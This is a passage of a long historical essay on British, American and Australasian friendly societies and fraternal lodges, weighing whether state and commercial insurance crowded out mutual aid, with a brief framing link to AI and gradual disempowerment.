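# When an outside provider replaces mutual dependence: historical precedents and what they imply for AI

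## Mutual aid, its replacements and what counts as withering

Mutual aid is help that members of a group owe one another and take turns giving, unlike charity, purchased help or state benefits. In nineteenth-century English-speaking countries, its main organised form was the club that insured wage earners against sickness and death. The British called these clubs friendly societies, while North Americans called theirs fraternal orders and put more emphasis on ritual and life insurance. During the twentieth century, governments and commercial insurers took over most of what the clubs did, and most clubs shrank or turned into something else. Historians still disagree about how much the takeover caused these changes in the clubs.

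### A lodge at work

Lincoln Lodge No. 49 in Benwood, West Virginia, was a branch of the Independent Order of Odd Fellows, one of the largest American orders, and met every Saturday evening. Its *Constitution and By-Laws* (1907) required an applicant to be a white man of at least twenty-one who believed in a Supreme Being, had a respectable livelihood and was free of disease. Saloonkeepers, bartenders and professional gamblers could not join. Two members had to recommend the applicant, and a committee of three looked into his character. Members then voted with white and black balls, and three black balls were enough to reject him.

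Entry cost $5 for a man in his twenties and rose by steps to $15 for a man in his late forties. Nobody aged fifty or over could join. A new member had to pass through three degrees, at $2.50 each, before he could claim sick pay. His regular dues were $1.40 a quarter, ten cents of which went into a fund for hiring nurses. Each member also paid a dollar whenever another member died.

A full member who fell ill received nothing for the first week, then $5 a week for thirteen weeks, $2.50 a week for the next thirty-nine, and $1 a week after that for as long as the illness lasted. When he died, the lodge paid $100 towards his funeral. One of the two senior officers, the Noble Grand or the Vice Grand, had to visit him within twenty-four hours of hearing that he was sick and at least once a week afterwards, unless the disease was contagious or he lived more than two miles from the lodge room. If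 he needed someone to sit up with him at night, the secretary sent written notices to members, working up the membership list from the bottom. When the next man fell ill, the secretary resumed where he had stopped. The lodge could hire a nurse instead of sending members, but a member who ignored his notice without a good excuse faced a fine.

The visits were partly inspections. A member found drunk while on sick pay lost the pay and could lose his membership. All sickness insurance creates what economists call moral hazard, because a man with sick pay has less reason to go to work with a bad back. *The Friendly Planet* (Downing, 2015), a history of these clubs in Britain, Australasia and the United States, describes the usual defences. New members served a waiting period, benefits stayed below full wages, a doctor certified the illness, and volunteers known as sick stewards called at the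 house. Ordinary members kept watch too, and the minute books record many reprimands to men seen in a pub or at work.

How well this worked seems to have depended on how well members knew one another. Downing studied official returns from New Zealand branches in the 1870s and 1880s, which recorded members' ages as well as their claims. He found that higher benefits did not bring more claims, but that branches had more claims if they were larger, were growing faster or had grown richer. He could not tell whether members of big branches were harder to watch or felt they owed the branch less.

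A member who thought the Benwood lodge had cheated him could demand a committee of five, cross-examine the witnesses, and appeal to the state body. Courts sometimes declined to settle such disputes. *Friendly Society Case* (Daily Telegraph, Napier, 1900) reports that George Church sued an Oddfellows lodge in Auckland after it stopped his sick pay because he had taken some light employment. The magistrate ruled that he had no jurisdiction because the order's directors in England had already arbitrated the claim.

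Members governed the lodge themselves. At Benwood they elected officers for six months at a time. Except for the secretary and the treasurer, a man who had held an office had to be out of it for a year before he could run for it again against a qualified rival. The finance committee's accounts were posted on the lodge room wall. Because offices rotated so often, about half of the roughly sixty-five full members on the printed roll had already served as Noble Grand. The secretary earned $10 a quarter, less than half of what the lodge paid its janitor.

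British lodges commonly hired a doctor as well, for a flat yearly fee per member, sick or well. *Does Contract Practice Pay?* (1902) gives the accounts of Alfred Cox, who looked after 150 members of a Shepherds lodge and 75 Druids. The Shepherds paid him 3 shillings a head each year and the Druids slightly more by the end. The men earned between 25 and 38 shillings a week, so a year's doctoring cost each of them less than a day's wage. Over three and a half years, Cox saw lodge patients 1,708 times, for about 1s 4d a visit. His private patients, who were also working people, paid an average of about 2s 3d a visit after bad debts. He put his expenses at a shilling a visit, so he earned around fourpence from each lodge visit.

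Doctors took the work because there were many of them and few affluent patients. *Hospital and Institutional News* (1912) put the usual rate at 4 shillings and reported plenty of competition for the posts. Lodge members were mostly healthy men in steady work, and a popular club doctor could expect separate fees for delivering their babies and treating their families. Westrup (1911), a Salisbury doctor, complained about the terms in a letter titled *Practitioners, Friendly Societies, and the Bill*. He asked how a solicitor would enjoy being on call day and night, all year, for 6 shillings, when doctors did it for 4.

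### How many people belonged

Britain had about 6 million friendly society members in 1904, according to the figure Downing uses. In New Zealand, an estimated 22 per cent of adult men belonged in 1914. Dues were low enough to allow such wide membership. Even in the Manchester Unity of Oddfellows, one of the more expensive British societies, contributions never exceeded 4 per cent of an unskilled northern labourer's wage between 1867 and the mid-1890s.

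Beito's *From Mutual Aid to Welfare State* (2000) gives what he calls a conservative estimate that a third of adult men in the United States belonged to lodges in 1910. Other counts are hard to reconcile. In a 1901 article that appears in History Matters' *An Early Sociologist Surveys the Fraternal Orders*, the sociologist B. H. Meyer counted about 600 societies with five and a half million members, or one American in fifteen. Downing cites a figure of one in ten for 1897. Some of the confusion comes from counting memberships as people, since some men belonged to several lodges at once. Meyer's total also includes the Freemasons and some "social" members who paid dues but had no claim to benefits. The American figures are therefore a better guide to how many men belonged to lodges than to how many had sickness insurance.

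### Care by kin

Most help came from outside the clubs. A lodge that paid a man $5 a week still relied on someone at home, usually a wife, mother or daughter, to cook, wash and nurse. The Benwood lodge excluded women, anyone over fifty and anyone already ill, and these people turned first to relatives. Grown children took in ageing parents, grandmothers minded infants, and brothers lent money or found one another jobs. The English Poor Law of 1601 made part of this a legal duty by making parents, grandparents and children liable for supporting relatives who could not support themselves. Exchanges within families ran over decades, with no contract to enforce them. A daughter who nursed her mother might hope for the same from her own children thirty years later. Families kept no minute books, so claims that kin care rose or fell rest on indirect evidence, such as who lived with whom and who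 sent money to whom.

### What replaced them

The replacements arrived over about a century, and each took over a different part of the work.

- **From the 1850s, commercial insurance.** Companies sold small life and burial policies to working families and sent agents to collect the premiums at the door. By 1899, according to *"Medical Aid" and "Friendly" Societies*, many modern insurance companies also threw in a doctor's services with the policy. Sick pay was harder for them. The president of the Prudential Insurance Company conceded in 1909 that only fraternal bodies, which knew and supervised their members, could safely insure it.
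- **From 1897, workers' compensation.** Britain made employers in many industries liable for accidents at work. In the United States, by Beito's account, no state had such a scheme in 1910 and nearly all had one by 1931.
- **1908, British old-age pensions.** Parliament granted a means-tested pension, paid from taxes, to people of seventy and over.
- **1911, British health insurance.** Most manual workers had to insure, and friendly societies could register as approved societies, the bodies that ran the scheme for their own members.
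- **1935, US Social Security.** Congress set up old-age insurance funded by a payroll tax, and helped the states to pay for unemployment insurance and for aid to poor children and the elderly.
- **1948, the post-war British system.** National Insurance and the National Health Service began in July, and the approved societies lost their role.

A club could decline after one of these dates for unrelated reasons. Economists speak of crowding out only when outside provision causes private or mutual provision to fall, and of crowding in when it causes a rise. Beito blames the welfare state for part of the American decline, but he also lists commercial insurers, radio, the movies and a campaign by medical associations against lodge doctors, and he admits that the welfare state's exact share is hard to trace. Outside provision can also help mutual aid. Many elderly British members had for years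 drawn sick pay that was effectively a pension, so a state pension might relieve a society's funds as easily as it took away a reason to join.

### Four ways to wither

Withering here means a lasting fall in membership, function, participation, or the capacity to act together. These often, but not always, fell together, so writers who measure different ones can reach opposite conclusions about the same society.

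Membership is the easiest to count, and it can fall while the work goes on. A branch that stopped attracting young men still owed sick pay to the old ones, so its claims could rise as its numbers shrank. Function, meaning the jobs a society does for its members, can be lost without the membership list showing it. Downing recounts that the American Odd Fellows gave up their sickness benefit scheme and carried on as a fraternity. In the 1930s the Security Benefit Association, a Kansas-based order, closed its orphanage on the grounds that public money now supported dependent children. Beito describes the American societies of the 1940s as places for socializing and life insurance, with the mutual aid mostly gone.

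Participation covers turning up, voting, holding office and recruiting. The average lodge in the Manchester Unity grew from 66 members in 1845 to nearly 200 in 1929. Over the same period English lodges met less and less often, with most of the change coming before 1907. Downing also collected 282 attendance counts from the minute books of five lodges, and in more than four-fifths of them no more than 15 per cent of members were present. However, 232 of the counts came from one lodge in Conway, Wales, all from 1914 or later, when state health insurance was already running. The evidence of poorly attended meetings before then rests on about fifty counts from four lodges, and is too noisy to show a trend. The records of lodge size and meeting dates come from far more branches, and they support the same conclusion, that British societies at the start of the twentieth century had more members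 than ever but most of those members had little to do with running them.

The capacity to act together, meaning members' ability to make a decision that binds them all and enforce it despite resistance, is harder to measure. In 1834 the parent branch of the Royal Foresters, in Leeds, insisted that it alone could change the rules, and most of the branches left and founded the Ancient Order of Foresters, according to Archives Hub. Later in the century the Foresters and the Oddfellows faced a perhaps harder test. Their early contributions had been too low to cover the benefits they promised, and charging everyone the same made the problem worse. They moved to rates that rose with age at entry, which left some members worse off. Head offices pushed the change through, but members had voted for the officers and accepted their authority. So a society with low attendance could still make a painful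 decision.

The American orders had the opposite problem. By the 1890s they had millions of members, and a membership count would have shown them at their strongest, but most of them recognised that their way of charging for life insurance could not last. They could not agree on a remedy because they were competing for the same recruits, and they reformed only when state legislatures forced them to, beginning in 1912.

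### Two kinds of dependence

The men of the Benwood lodge depended on one another. Each man's sick pay came out of the others' dues, and a member who sat up with a neighbour in March might need someone to sit up with him in April. An outside provider, which can be a state, a firm or a machine, supplies the benefit but won't need the members' help in return. Once it does so reliably, the neighbours no longer need each other for that purpose.

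The provider may still need them, but how much it does is a separate matter. The club doctor is a small example. He was not a member, and nobody was obliged to nurse him when he fell ill. But he needed the lodge's money, other doctors wanted his post, and the members could replace him. That is why Westrup was angry and his patients paid so little for a doctor.

States and firms also differ in what they need from the people they provide for. A welfare state can end its citizens' need for each other's sick pay while still needing them as taxpayers and voters, and in wartime as soldiers. An insurance company needs premiums, so its customers can threaten to leave, but they have no vote on how it runs. Someone who gave up his lodge for a state pension lost a body in which he might have held office, but he could still influence the state as long as it wanted something he could withhold.

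AI has revived interest in these cases because machines may come to supply much of the work, advice and care that people now give one another, and much of the labour that governments and firms now need from people. If both kinds of dependence weakened at once, people might lose influence over economies, states and culture, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

The lessons we can draw from this history depend on which of three main accounts is right. Beito and others who admire the lodges hold that outside provision destroyed institutions that worked. Sceptics reply that the societies' finances or fellowship were already failing before the state began providing help. Defenders of public provision argue that it improved on a patchy system that had excluded many of the people who most needed help.

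## The view that outside provision destroyed mutual aid

The oldest version of this view comes from *Democracy in America* by Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s. He noticed that Americans formed associations for nearly everything, from building inns to sending missionaries abroad, whereas he expected the government to lead new undertakings in France and a man of rank to lead them in England. He thought equality explained the difference. A great landowner could get things done because his dependants had to help him, while the citizens of a democracy were independent but individually weak, and could do very little unless they learned to work together.

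Tocqueville disagreed with the many countrymen of his who thought the government should do whatever individuals no longer could. He thought a government might replace a few of the largest American companies, but never the many small undertakings that citizens ran every day. He also thought that relying on government would leave individuals even less able to act, because people learned to combine through practice. The more government "stands in the place of associations", he wrote, the more individuals would lose "the notion of combining together" and need its help, which would give the government still more to do.

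Later writers have applied Tocqueville's prediction of a spiral to lodges, but it fits them imperfectly. He counted commercial companies as associations, so his warning does not obviously cover a worker who gave up his lodge for a life insurance firm. He also thought that government could strengthen the habit of association by giving citizens work to do together. He credited American law with creating many small bodies for local administration, which obliged citizens to work together daily.

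The American sociologist Robert Nisbet moved the argument from skill to loyalty in *The Quest for Community* (1953). He argued that families, churches and local communities had held people's allegiance because they did work people could not live without, and that the affection grew out of this work. In a passage that appears in the Acton Institute's *Nisbet and Dalrymple on community, authority, function and tattoos*, he compares this affection to the comradeship of a military unit, which would not long outlast the permanent abolition of war. He concludes that no group will "long survive the disappearance of its chief reasons for being".

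Nisbet mainly blamed the centralised state. In *Excerpts from The Quest for Community* he writes that when a state absorbs the functions of a family, a local community or a trade union, the members' attachment to it soon weakens. But the same mechanism applies whoever takes over the functions. Schindler points out in *The Enduring Achievement and Unfinished Work of Robert Nisbet* that Nisbet held industrial capitalism responsible for much of what the household had lost. Nisbet also denied being nostalgic. He wanted new kinds of group, and feared that a state strong enough to destroy the old ones would stop new ones from forming.

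Nisbet's claim is hard to test, because if a group survives the loss of some function, a defender can say that the function was never its chief reason for being. This problem arises with families. A traditionalist blogger who shares much of Nisbet's outlook objects, in Oz Conservative's *Nisbet* (2019), that families still provide money and practical help, and that people marry for reasons besides economic advantage. Lodges are easier to study because they had written benefits and membership rolls, so a historian can see when a function ended and whether people left.

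### Beito's American case

The historian David Beito has made the fullest case that outside provision destroyed mutual aid, in an account that begins with doctors. He writes that "mutual aid was a creature of necessity" and that fraternal orders lost their main reason to exist when that necessity ended.

American lodges, like British ones, hired doctors for a flat yearly fee per member, an arrangement Americans called lodge practice. In *Lodge Doctors and the Poor* (1994), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), Beito puts the usual price at about two dollars a year, roughly a labourer's daily wage. A local medical society in Pennsylvania told its members to charge at least that much for a single house call at night. By 1910 the Foresters and the Fraternal Order of Eagles had more than 2,000 doctors under contract, caring for about 600,000 members.

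Small societies did the same. The Ladies Friends of Faith, a society of about 170 black women in New Orleans, elected a doctor, a druggist and an undertaker every year. Its minute book for the two years from August 1914 records 113 women drawing sick pay, 70 of whom saw the society's doctor. When members fell behind with their dues, often because they were ill or out of work, the society gave 24 of them extra time and took up collections for ten others.

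Critics in the medical profession said that lodges bought cheap and shoddy care. Beito counters with one critic's account of a Rhode Island lodge that rejected the lowest bid. Two doctors had bid each other down from $2 a head to $1.75, including medicines and minor surgery, but the lodge hired a third doctor, who had not bid, at $2. Some patients had doubts too. A study of black society members in New Orleans in the 1930s found that 56 per cent relied entirely on the society's doctor, while the rest sometimes paid a private one as well. One member said he would pay for a private doctor if he were really ill, because society doctors were too busy.

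Medical associations fought lodge practice because it undercut their members' fees. From the 1910s they expelled lodge doctors and pressed hospitals to turn lodge patients away. California's state society threatened to expel any doctor who contracted to treat families earning more than $75 a month. In 1914 a doctor wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that there was "scarcely a city in the country" without an edict against lodge practice, which Beito considers a slight exaggeration. In some places doctors organised to refuse care to members of offending lodges, even in emergencies. Stricter licensing had also reduced the supply of doctors, so presumably fewer of them were short of work. By the end of the 1930s lodge practice had almost disappeared.

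This campaign took the role of providing doctors away from the lodges, but no outside provider had made that role unnecessary. The medical associations offered no cheaper substitute, so a patient who lost his lodge doctor had to pay more for another. It is also unclear how much the sanctions achieved by themselves. More than 600 black societies in New Orleans still had doctors in the 1920s, about a decade after the campaign began, and the Depression arrived before the practice disappeared.

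Government provision is the next step in Beito's account. Mothers' pensions were monthly grants that states paid mainly to widows with children. No state paid them in 1910, but nearly all did by 1931, and workers' compensation spread over the same period. In 1915 a writer in the Eagles' magazine complained that the state was taking over work the order had pioneered. This made the order's benefits less attractive, he wrote, and "no fraternity can depend entirely on its recreational features to attract members".

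He was predicting a decline that had not yet happened. Shepherd (2024), in *Reciprocal Aid*, puts total fraternal membership at 6 million in 1899 and almost 10.6 million in 1907, and Beito estimates 18 million for 1920. These figures come from different counts, but they make a general collapse during the 1910s unlikely.

Mothers' pensions were also small. The number of families receiving them rose from 45,825 in 1921 to 93,620 in 1931, and each family got about $22 a month. At least nine million people carried fraternal insurance in 1931. In *After the Welfare State*, an essay collection circulated by the Centre for Independent Studies (2015), an Australian think tank, Beito himself uses this comparison to show how much more the lodges did than the government. But pensions that reached so few people can hardly have drawn many members out of the lodges by 1931.

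Workers' compensation covered far more people. *The Rise and Fall of Fraternal Insurance Organizations*, an essay sympathetic to the lodges, cites Beito for a link between compensation laws and many orders dropping disability insurance. The state was covering the same risk as the lodges had, so crowding out is at least plausible.

The evidence for this view is stronger from the 1930s, when the orders began to close the institutions they ran. Officials of the Security Benefit Association cited public funding when they closed its orphanage, and again several years later when they closed its home for the elderly. But people who want to close an expensive institution have a motive to find a respectable explanation, so the officials' statements are not conclusive.

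Mooseheart, a children's home that the Loyal Order of Moose ran near Aurora, Illinois, is a better test because it stayed open and added places. Applications still fell rapidly in the decades after the Depression, and cuts by the Moose cannot explain the decline. Beito attributes it to alternatives such as the federal programme of aid for poor children, though fewer parents were dying young by then, which would also have reduced applications. Together, Mooseheart and the Security Benefit Association are still fairly strong evidence that public money crowded out fraternal orphanages.

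### Green on Britain and Australia

David Green makes a parallel argument about Britain in *After the Welfare State*, writing that the state intervened when friendly societies were "at the height of their expansion". Registered societies had 2.75 million members in 1877, 3.6 million in 1887, 4.8 million in 1897 and 6.6 million in 1910, the year before Parliament passed the National Insurance Act. They gained an average of 85,000 members a year between 1877 and 1887, and 140,000 a year between 1897 and 1910. Including unregistered clubs, Green estimates that voluntary associations already covered at least nine million people when the government set out to insure twelve million.

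The societies were growing, but Green's figures make them look stronger than they were. The yearly gains rose partly because the societies were already bigger. Membership grew by about 2.7 per cent a year in the first period, 2.9 in the second and 2.5 in the third, so growth had slowed slightly before the state intervened. Of the 6.6 million members, 1.9 million belonged to specialised societies that paid no sick benefit, nearly half of them death and burial societies. Orders with branches, which had lodges and elected officers, had only 2.8 million members. The estimate of nine million also includes some 2.4 million people in unregistered clubs, which are much harder to count.

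Green values the societies for teaching members to govern themselves as well as for insuring them. The Manchester Unity of Oddfellows rotated its offices much as the Benwood lodge did, and expected every member to "go through the chairs". A new chairman might well be incompetent, so he chose an experienced member to sit on his right and whisper advice about the rules, and a friend to sit on his left for moral support. In this way, men with dull jobs learned to run a meeting. If Tocqueville was right that people learn to organize together by doing it, members who lost their lodge lost this practice as well as the lodge's sick pay.

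*The Rise and Fall of Fraternal Insurance Organizations* credits Green with documenting how state-financed medical care then forced the British societies out. Green extended his argument to Australia, where, as in Britain, societies kept doctors on fixed fees and the medical profession objected.

According to Harris (2018), in *Social Policy by Other Means*, British admirers of mutual aid have claimed that the societies were both part of a rich working-class social life and a viable alternative to state welfare. Green's numbers show that the societies were popular, but their viability depended on their finances, and a society can gain members while promising more than it can pay.

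### Need, provision and fellowship

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. People joined mutual aid societies because they needed insurance and care that they could not otherwise afford.
2. Outside providers, above all the state, then met that need.
3. Fellowship alone could not hold enough members, so the societies withered.
4. People then lost the habit of combining and came to depend more on government.

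There is good evidence that need drew people into mutual aid. An Illinois commission that surveyed Chicago in 1919 found that 93.5 per cent of black families had at least one member with life insurance, compared with 85.2 per cent of native white families, although black workers were mostly in low-paid jobs. In 1913 Isaac Rubinow, a leading advocate of government old-age insurance, singled out black Americans and immigrants as the groups in which the habit of mutual insurance was most developed.

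But the Chicago survey also found that fraternal orders had issued only slightly more than half of husbands' life insurance policies. Commercial companies presumably issued most of the rest, so private outside providers were already meeting much of the need for life insurance well before Social Security.

The Freemasons are a difficult case for the claim that fellowship alone could not keep members. They did not guarantee insurance and disapproved of men who joined for gain, yet about 12 per cent of adult white men in the United States belonged in 1930. Someone who agrees with Nisbet could answer that the Masons gave one another practical help informally. They paid for funerals, collected money for sick members and helped one another in business. The union leader Samuel Gompers recalled that a man hired by a mining company to watch him handed over the negatives of his photographs after the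 two exchanged Masonic signs. Welfare states do not provide such favours, so an order that offered contacts and company might keep its members long after it stopped offering insurance.

Several of Beito's causes, such as radio and films, are not state provision. Tax rules mattered more to the insurance business. During the Second World War the federal government controlled wages, and employers got around the controls by offering health insurance, which did not count as taxable income. The outside provider in this case was a commercial insurer with a tax advantage over the lodges. If a worker pays a quarter of each extra dollar he earns in tax, his employer can buy him $100 of insurance for $100, but he has to earn about $133 to have $100 left for a lodge.

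States also set minimum prices for fraternal life insurance. The orders' own national association began drafting model laws for this in 1891, and forty states had adopted some version by 1919. *The Rise and Fall of Fraternal Insurance Organizations* leaves open whether the aim was to keep the orders solvent or to stop them from undercutting one another.

Critics of government can fairly blame the state for the harm done by the tax rules, but Congress could remedy it by ending the tax advantage without changing Social Security. Beito recommends changing the tax rules to encourage mutual aid. He is cautious about the effect of the welfare state itself, and concedes in *The Rise and Fall of Fraternal Insurance Organizations* that the extent of displacement "is not well documented".

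Most of the writers who make this case want smaller government, and so do their publishers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Beito's summary of his research, and another essay in *After the Welfare State* calls the welfare state "a political strategy to control people". But Harris (2007), in *The mixed economy of welfare*, traces the revival of research on non-state welfare to critics on both sides of politics in the 1970s and 1980s. Many of the numbers also come from people with other sympathies. Green took his breakdown of the 1910 membership from William Beveridge, whose 1942 report shaped the post-war British welfare state. The figures are therefore more trustworthy than the polemics, and the weak part of the case is the inference from them that outside provision caused the decline of mutual aid.

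Samuel Hammond (2019) accepts the causal claim but does not regret the result, because he believes that public and commercial insurance were far more efficient than what they replaced. In *It (Still) Takes a Nation*, he argues for the welfare state from classical liberal principles. He calls welfare expansions such as the New Deal the "most definitive" cause of the societies' decline, though he thinks the decline began earlier, with commercial insurance. His agreement adds little evidence, since he draws on Beito for the American history.

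States adopted mothers' pensions and workers' compensation at different times, so comparing states would be a stronger test than anything officials wrote in their magazines. If these programmes drove people out of lodges, membership should have fallen first in the states that adopted them first, after allowing for differences in wages and immigration. Beito relies mainly on the histories of particular orders, which are good evidence of why a home closed but much weaker evidence of what caused a national trend.

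The last step, Tocqueville's spiral, has the least support. We cannot tell from a fall in applications to an orphanage whether the people who stopped applying had become worse at organising anything else. Beito's own view of the future is also hard to reconcile with the spiral. He thinks any revival of mutual aid will remain limited unless the old necessity returns, which implies that people would organise again if they had to, but on Tocqueville's account they might have lost the ability by then.

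Timing is a problem for the whole argument. In *Herbert Emery on David Beito*, Emery (2000) objects that the two largest American orders that paid sick benefits were already scaling them back before government offered a substitute.

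## The view that the societies were failing before the state arrived

Emery developed this objection in *From Defining Characteristic to Vitiation of Principle* (2006), a history of sick pay in the Independent Order of Odd Fellows. The order, to which the Benwood lodge belonged, was the largest sickness insurer in the United States. It dismantled its sick benefit between the 1860s and the 1920s. Emery argues that the order's own members had come to want the insurance less, and rejects the idea that government and commercial insurers crowded it out, because they did not enter the market until well after 1920.

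His dates suggest that the state did little to crowd out the benefit. Workers' compensation spread after 1910, half a century after the lodges began to retreat from sick pay, so it cannot explain the retreat. It may have hastened the end of the benefit, because it paid for accidents at work that might otherwise have led to a claim on the lodge. The retreat was also slow, since the Benwood lodge still paid sick pay in 1907.

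### Age, savings and the demand for sick pay

Members probably wanted less insurance because they were getting older and had more savings. A man of twenty-two with a baby and no savings cannot go a month without wages. By forty-five he may own his house and have grown sons in work, so he can cover a short illness from his own savings, which economists call self-insurance. He may then resent paying dues for other men's illnesses. Emery and his co-author George Emery titled their 1999 book on the order *A Young Man's Benefit*.

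British records fit this explanation only in part. In the Manchester Unity of Oddfellows in the 1890s, members were most likely to quit at twenty-three and steadily less likely afterwards. Downing suggests that some men joined for protection while young and left once they had savings. But few men can have saved much by twenty-three, and the older members, who supposedly needed the insurance least, were the ones who stayed.

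Older men had good reason to stay because they were ill more often and because a man who left after twenty years lost all the money he had paid in. He might keep his insurance even if he would never have bought it as a new member. The low rate of quitting among older men therefore neither supports nor refutes the savings explanation.

Downing instead says that the American order made its decision because it had come to see the scheme as unfit for purpose. The two explanations are compatible, since members with savings would have wanted sick pay even less if the scheme was a bad bargain for them. It was a bad bargain for many people because of how most early lodges charged for insurance.

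### Flat dues in an ageing lodge

Early lodges usually charged every member the same dues, whatever his age. Founders often copied a neighbouring society's dues or undercut them to attract members. In the simplest arrangement, called pay-as-you-go, each year's dues paid for that year's claims.

To see what could go wrong, suppose a lodge pays a sick member 10 shillings a week and splits the cost equally among its members. On average, men under forty are ill for one week a year, men from forty to fifty-nine for two weeks, and men of sixty or over for eight.

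| | Under 40 | 40 to 59 | 60 and over | Weeks of sick pay | Yearly cost per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lodge | 80 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 12s |
| Thirty years later | 40 | 40 | 20 | 280 | 28s |
| After recruitment falls | 20 | 40 | 20 | 260 | 32s 6d |

The lodge has a hundred members both when it opens and thirty years later, but the cost per member more than doubles because the members are older. A man of twenty-five costs the lodge only about 10 shillings a year, so he would do better to join a new lodge where everyone is young. If enough young men do that, total claims fall slightly, but fewer members share the bill and each pays more. The next young man then has even less reason to join.

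The lodge could hold its dues at 12 shillings a year, but this would only postpone the shortfall. A man who joined at twenty and lived to seventy would pay in 600 shillings and draw about 1,400.

Actuaries recommended that lodges charge enough to build up a reserve while members were young. They also recommended graduated contributions, which meant higher dues for men who joined later in life. If we ignore interest and early deaths, a man who joins the invented lodge at twenty has to pay 28 shillings a year to cover his own claims up to seventy. A man who joins at forty has to pay 40 shillings a year, because he has missed the years when he would have paid in more than he drew out.

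A pay-as-you-go scheme can last indefinitely if enough young people keep joining. Governments can run pensions this way because they can make the young pay, but a lodge had to persuade them to join while competing with other lodges for the same recruits.

### What reform achieved in Britain

The Manchester Unity introduced graduated contributions for new members in 1853 and extended them to existing members from 1874. The Ancient Order of Foresters, which was about as large, moved more slowly. In 1871 its leaders told its branches, called courts, to charge new members by age. Many courts ignored this, and in 1885 the order suspended 52 of them. A year later about a tenth of its English courts still charged flat dues, compared with 1 per cent of the Manchester Unity's English lodges.

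Downing compared the two orders using the official valuations for 1881 to 1886. A valuation counted a branch's savings and the dues its current members were expected to pay as assets, and compared these with the benefits those members were expected to draw. The Oddfellows lodges had assets worth 96 per cent of expected benefits, and the Foresters courts had 84 per cent. One Yorkshire court, founded in 1834 and still charging flat dues, had 23 per cent.

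The Oddfellows also had a stronger central office, so differences in dues may not explain the whole gap between the orders. A comparison within the Foresters is more informative. Of 90 English courts that still charged flat dues in 1880, 46 per cent had closed by 1907, compared with 22 per cent of courts that charged only new members by age and 10 per cent of courts that charged everyone by age. Courts with flat dues tended to be older and smaller, and some would have closed anyway. After allowing for such differences, Downing still found that charging by age cut the chance of closure by roughly eight to ten percentage points.

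In 1886, courts with graduated contributions recruited about eight new members for every hundred existing ones, compared with about five in courts with flat dues. Many branches had resisted graduated contributions because they feared losing recruits to cheaper rivals, but perhaps young men could see which courts were likely to last.

A closure was not necessarily disastrous for members. In a sample of 472 Oddfellows lodges between 1850 and 1879, 42 per cent of the closures were mergers with other lodges, and the order's directories listed lack of funds as the cause of only 2 per cent. But small independent clubs were much less likely to survive than branches of the big orders. The actuary Alfred Watson randomly sampled 1,000 clubs from the official register in 1880 and found that only 450 were still operating in 1905. About four-fifths of the Oddfellows lodges survived a similar period.

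By the valuation of 1899 to 1902, the Manchester Unity, the largest order, had enough assets as a whole to cover its promises. This counts against the view that the societies were bound to fail. The flaw in their finances was real, but the Unity had made substantial progress in correcting it several years before Parliament introduced old-age pensions.

### The argument over insolvency before 1908

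Historians have nevertheless used the societies' finances to explain why Britain introduced state pensions. Bentley Gilbert argued in 1965 that the societies were close to insolvency because so many elderly members were drawing sick pay as a pension, and that they therefore dropped their opposition to a state scheme.

The societies' leaders did become more willing to accept state involvement. In 1891 the head of the Oddfellows declared, "We resent state interference in our affairs." Within fifteen years a representative of the order promised to support a suitable pension if it was separate from the Poor Law and gave the government no power over the order's management. But the order's finances were improving over the same period, so the change is hard to attribute to desperation. Gilbert's explanation may fit particular lodges better. Edward Brabrook, a former government registrar of friendly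 societies, wrote in 1905 that nearly half of the Oddfellows lodges still had a shortfall, and one lodge's surplus did not pay another lodge's debts.

Broten (2010), in *From Sickness to Death*, tested Gilbert's account with the Foresters' records. He estimated each branch's probability of ruin and found that the branches had old members but were more financially stable than historians had assumed. If he is right, the 1908 pensions owed more to political compromise than to a crisis in the societies.

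Much of the disagreement is over what counts as insolvency. A valuation assumes that no one will join, that members will leave only by dying, and that dues and benefits won't change. Broten and others object that lodges kept recruiting. When a member left, his lodge kept his past dues and no longer owed him anything. A lodge in trouble could also raise a special levy or ask other lodges for help. Forecasts of insolvency also had a poor record. In 1845 the actuary Francis Neison calculated that the Oddfellows would be almost £10 million short by 1865, but the order kept growing.

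Downing thinks these objections go too far. Between 1852 and 1900, no more than 4.5 per cent of the Oddfellows left in any year, and the men most likely to leave were young and had paid in little. Struggling lodges also received little help from other lodges. A central relief fund paid out £8,158 between 1891 and 1900, when the lodges together held more than £6 million, and it expected the lodges it helped to reform in return.

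He also defends the actuaries' forecasts of sickness. In about 385 New Zealand branches between 1905 and 1909, the cost of sick pay was on average within 1 per cent of the forecast, but in three out of ten branches the forecast was wrong by more than 30 per cent.

Broten's estimates and the valuations are useful for different purposes. A branch with plenty of cash and some young members might be in no danger of running out of money soon, yet still be unable to keep its promises to those members in old age. Whether it could keep them depended on who joined next.

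### Why recruits got older

Recruits to the Oddfellows got older between 1862 and 1904, with young men making up a shrinking share of new members.

Downing puts part of the blame on members recruiting people they knew, which historians usually count as a strength. Members could vouch for these recruits, which helped keep out the sick and the dishonest, but people's friends tend to be about their own age. In the surviving proposal books of five Foresters courts, about a quarter of recruits were at least as old as the member who proposed or seconded them. The rest were younger, but often not by much.

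He simulated this in 100,000 imaginary lodges, each starting with eighteen men in their twenties. After forty years, the average member was 61 if recruits were on average the same age as the men who recruited them, and 44 if they were on average eight years younger.

Any club started by young men will age to some extent, and Downing accepts that the simulation exaggerates the ageing beyond that, because real members could have noticed the problem and looked for younger recruits. He checked for signs of this in the registers of four branches in England and Australia, and found that the ages of recruits rose and fell more or less at random. The sample is small, but it suggests that members could know in principle that their lodge needed young men and still keep proposing their friends.

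### The American life insurance orders

Most American orders sold life insurance, and they put off reform for much longer. They too ran on a pay-as-you-go basis, so a young man in an order with many elderly members paid for a lot of death claims. He could usually find a newer order that charged less, so the first order to raise its prices risked losing recruits.

The state laws that began in 1912 made the orders build up reserves and submit to regular valuations. Downing argues that the orders could no longer compete once they had to charge the full cost of their promises, and went into terminal decline. He does not think this was inevitable. In Britain, a government registrar had supported the societies and encouraged them to reform, and the big orders had mostly done so before they faced a rival state scheme.

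The American case does not fully support either side. Government action did hurt the orders, but through regulation rather than by offering people a substitute. The insurance the orders lost had also been cheap partly because its price left out costs that someone would eventually have had to pay. And the decline was slow. By Beito's count, at least nine million people still had fraternal insurance in 1931, almost two decades after the first of these laws, so the laws better explain a gradual loss of business than a sudden collapse.

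### Bigger lodges and emptier meetings

The societies could also have been failing as places where people met and ran things together. J. F. Wilkinson, an Oddfellow who wrote a history of the movement, complained in 1888 that 90 per cent of members stayed away except on quarter nights or when the lodge specially summoned them.

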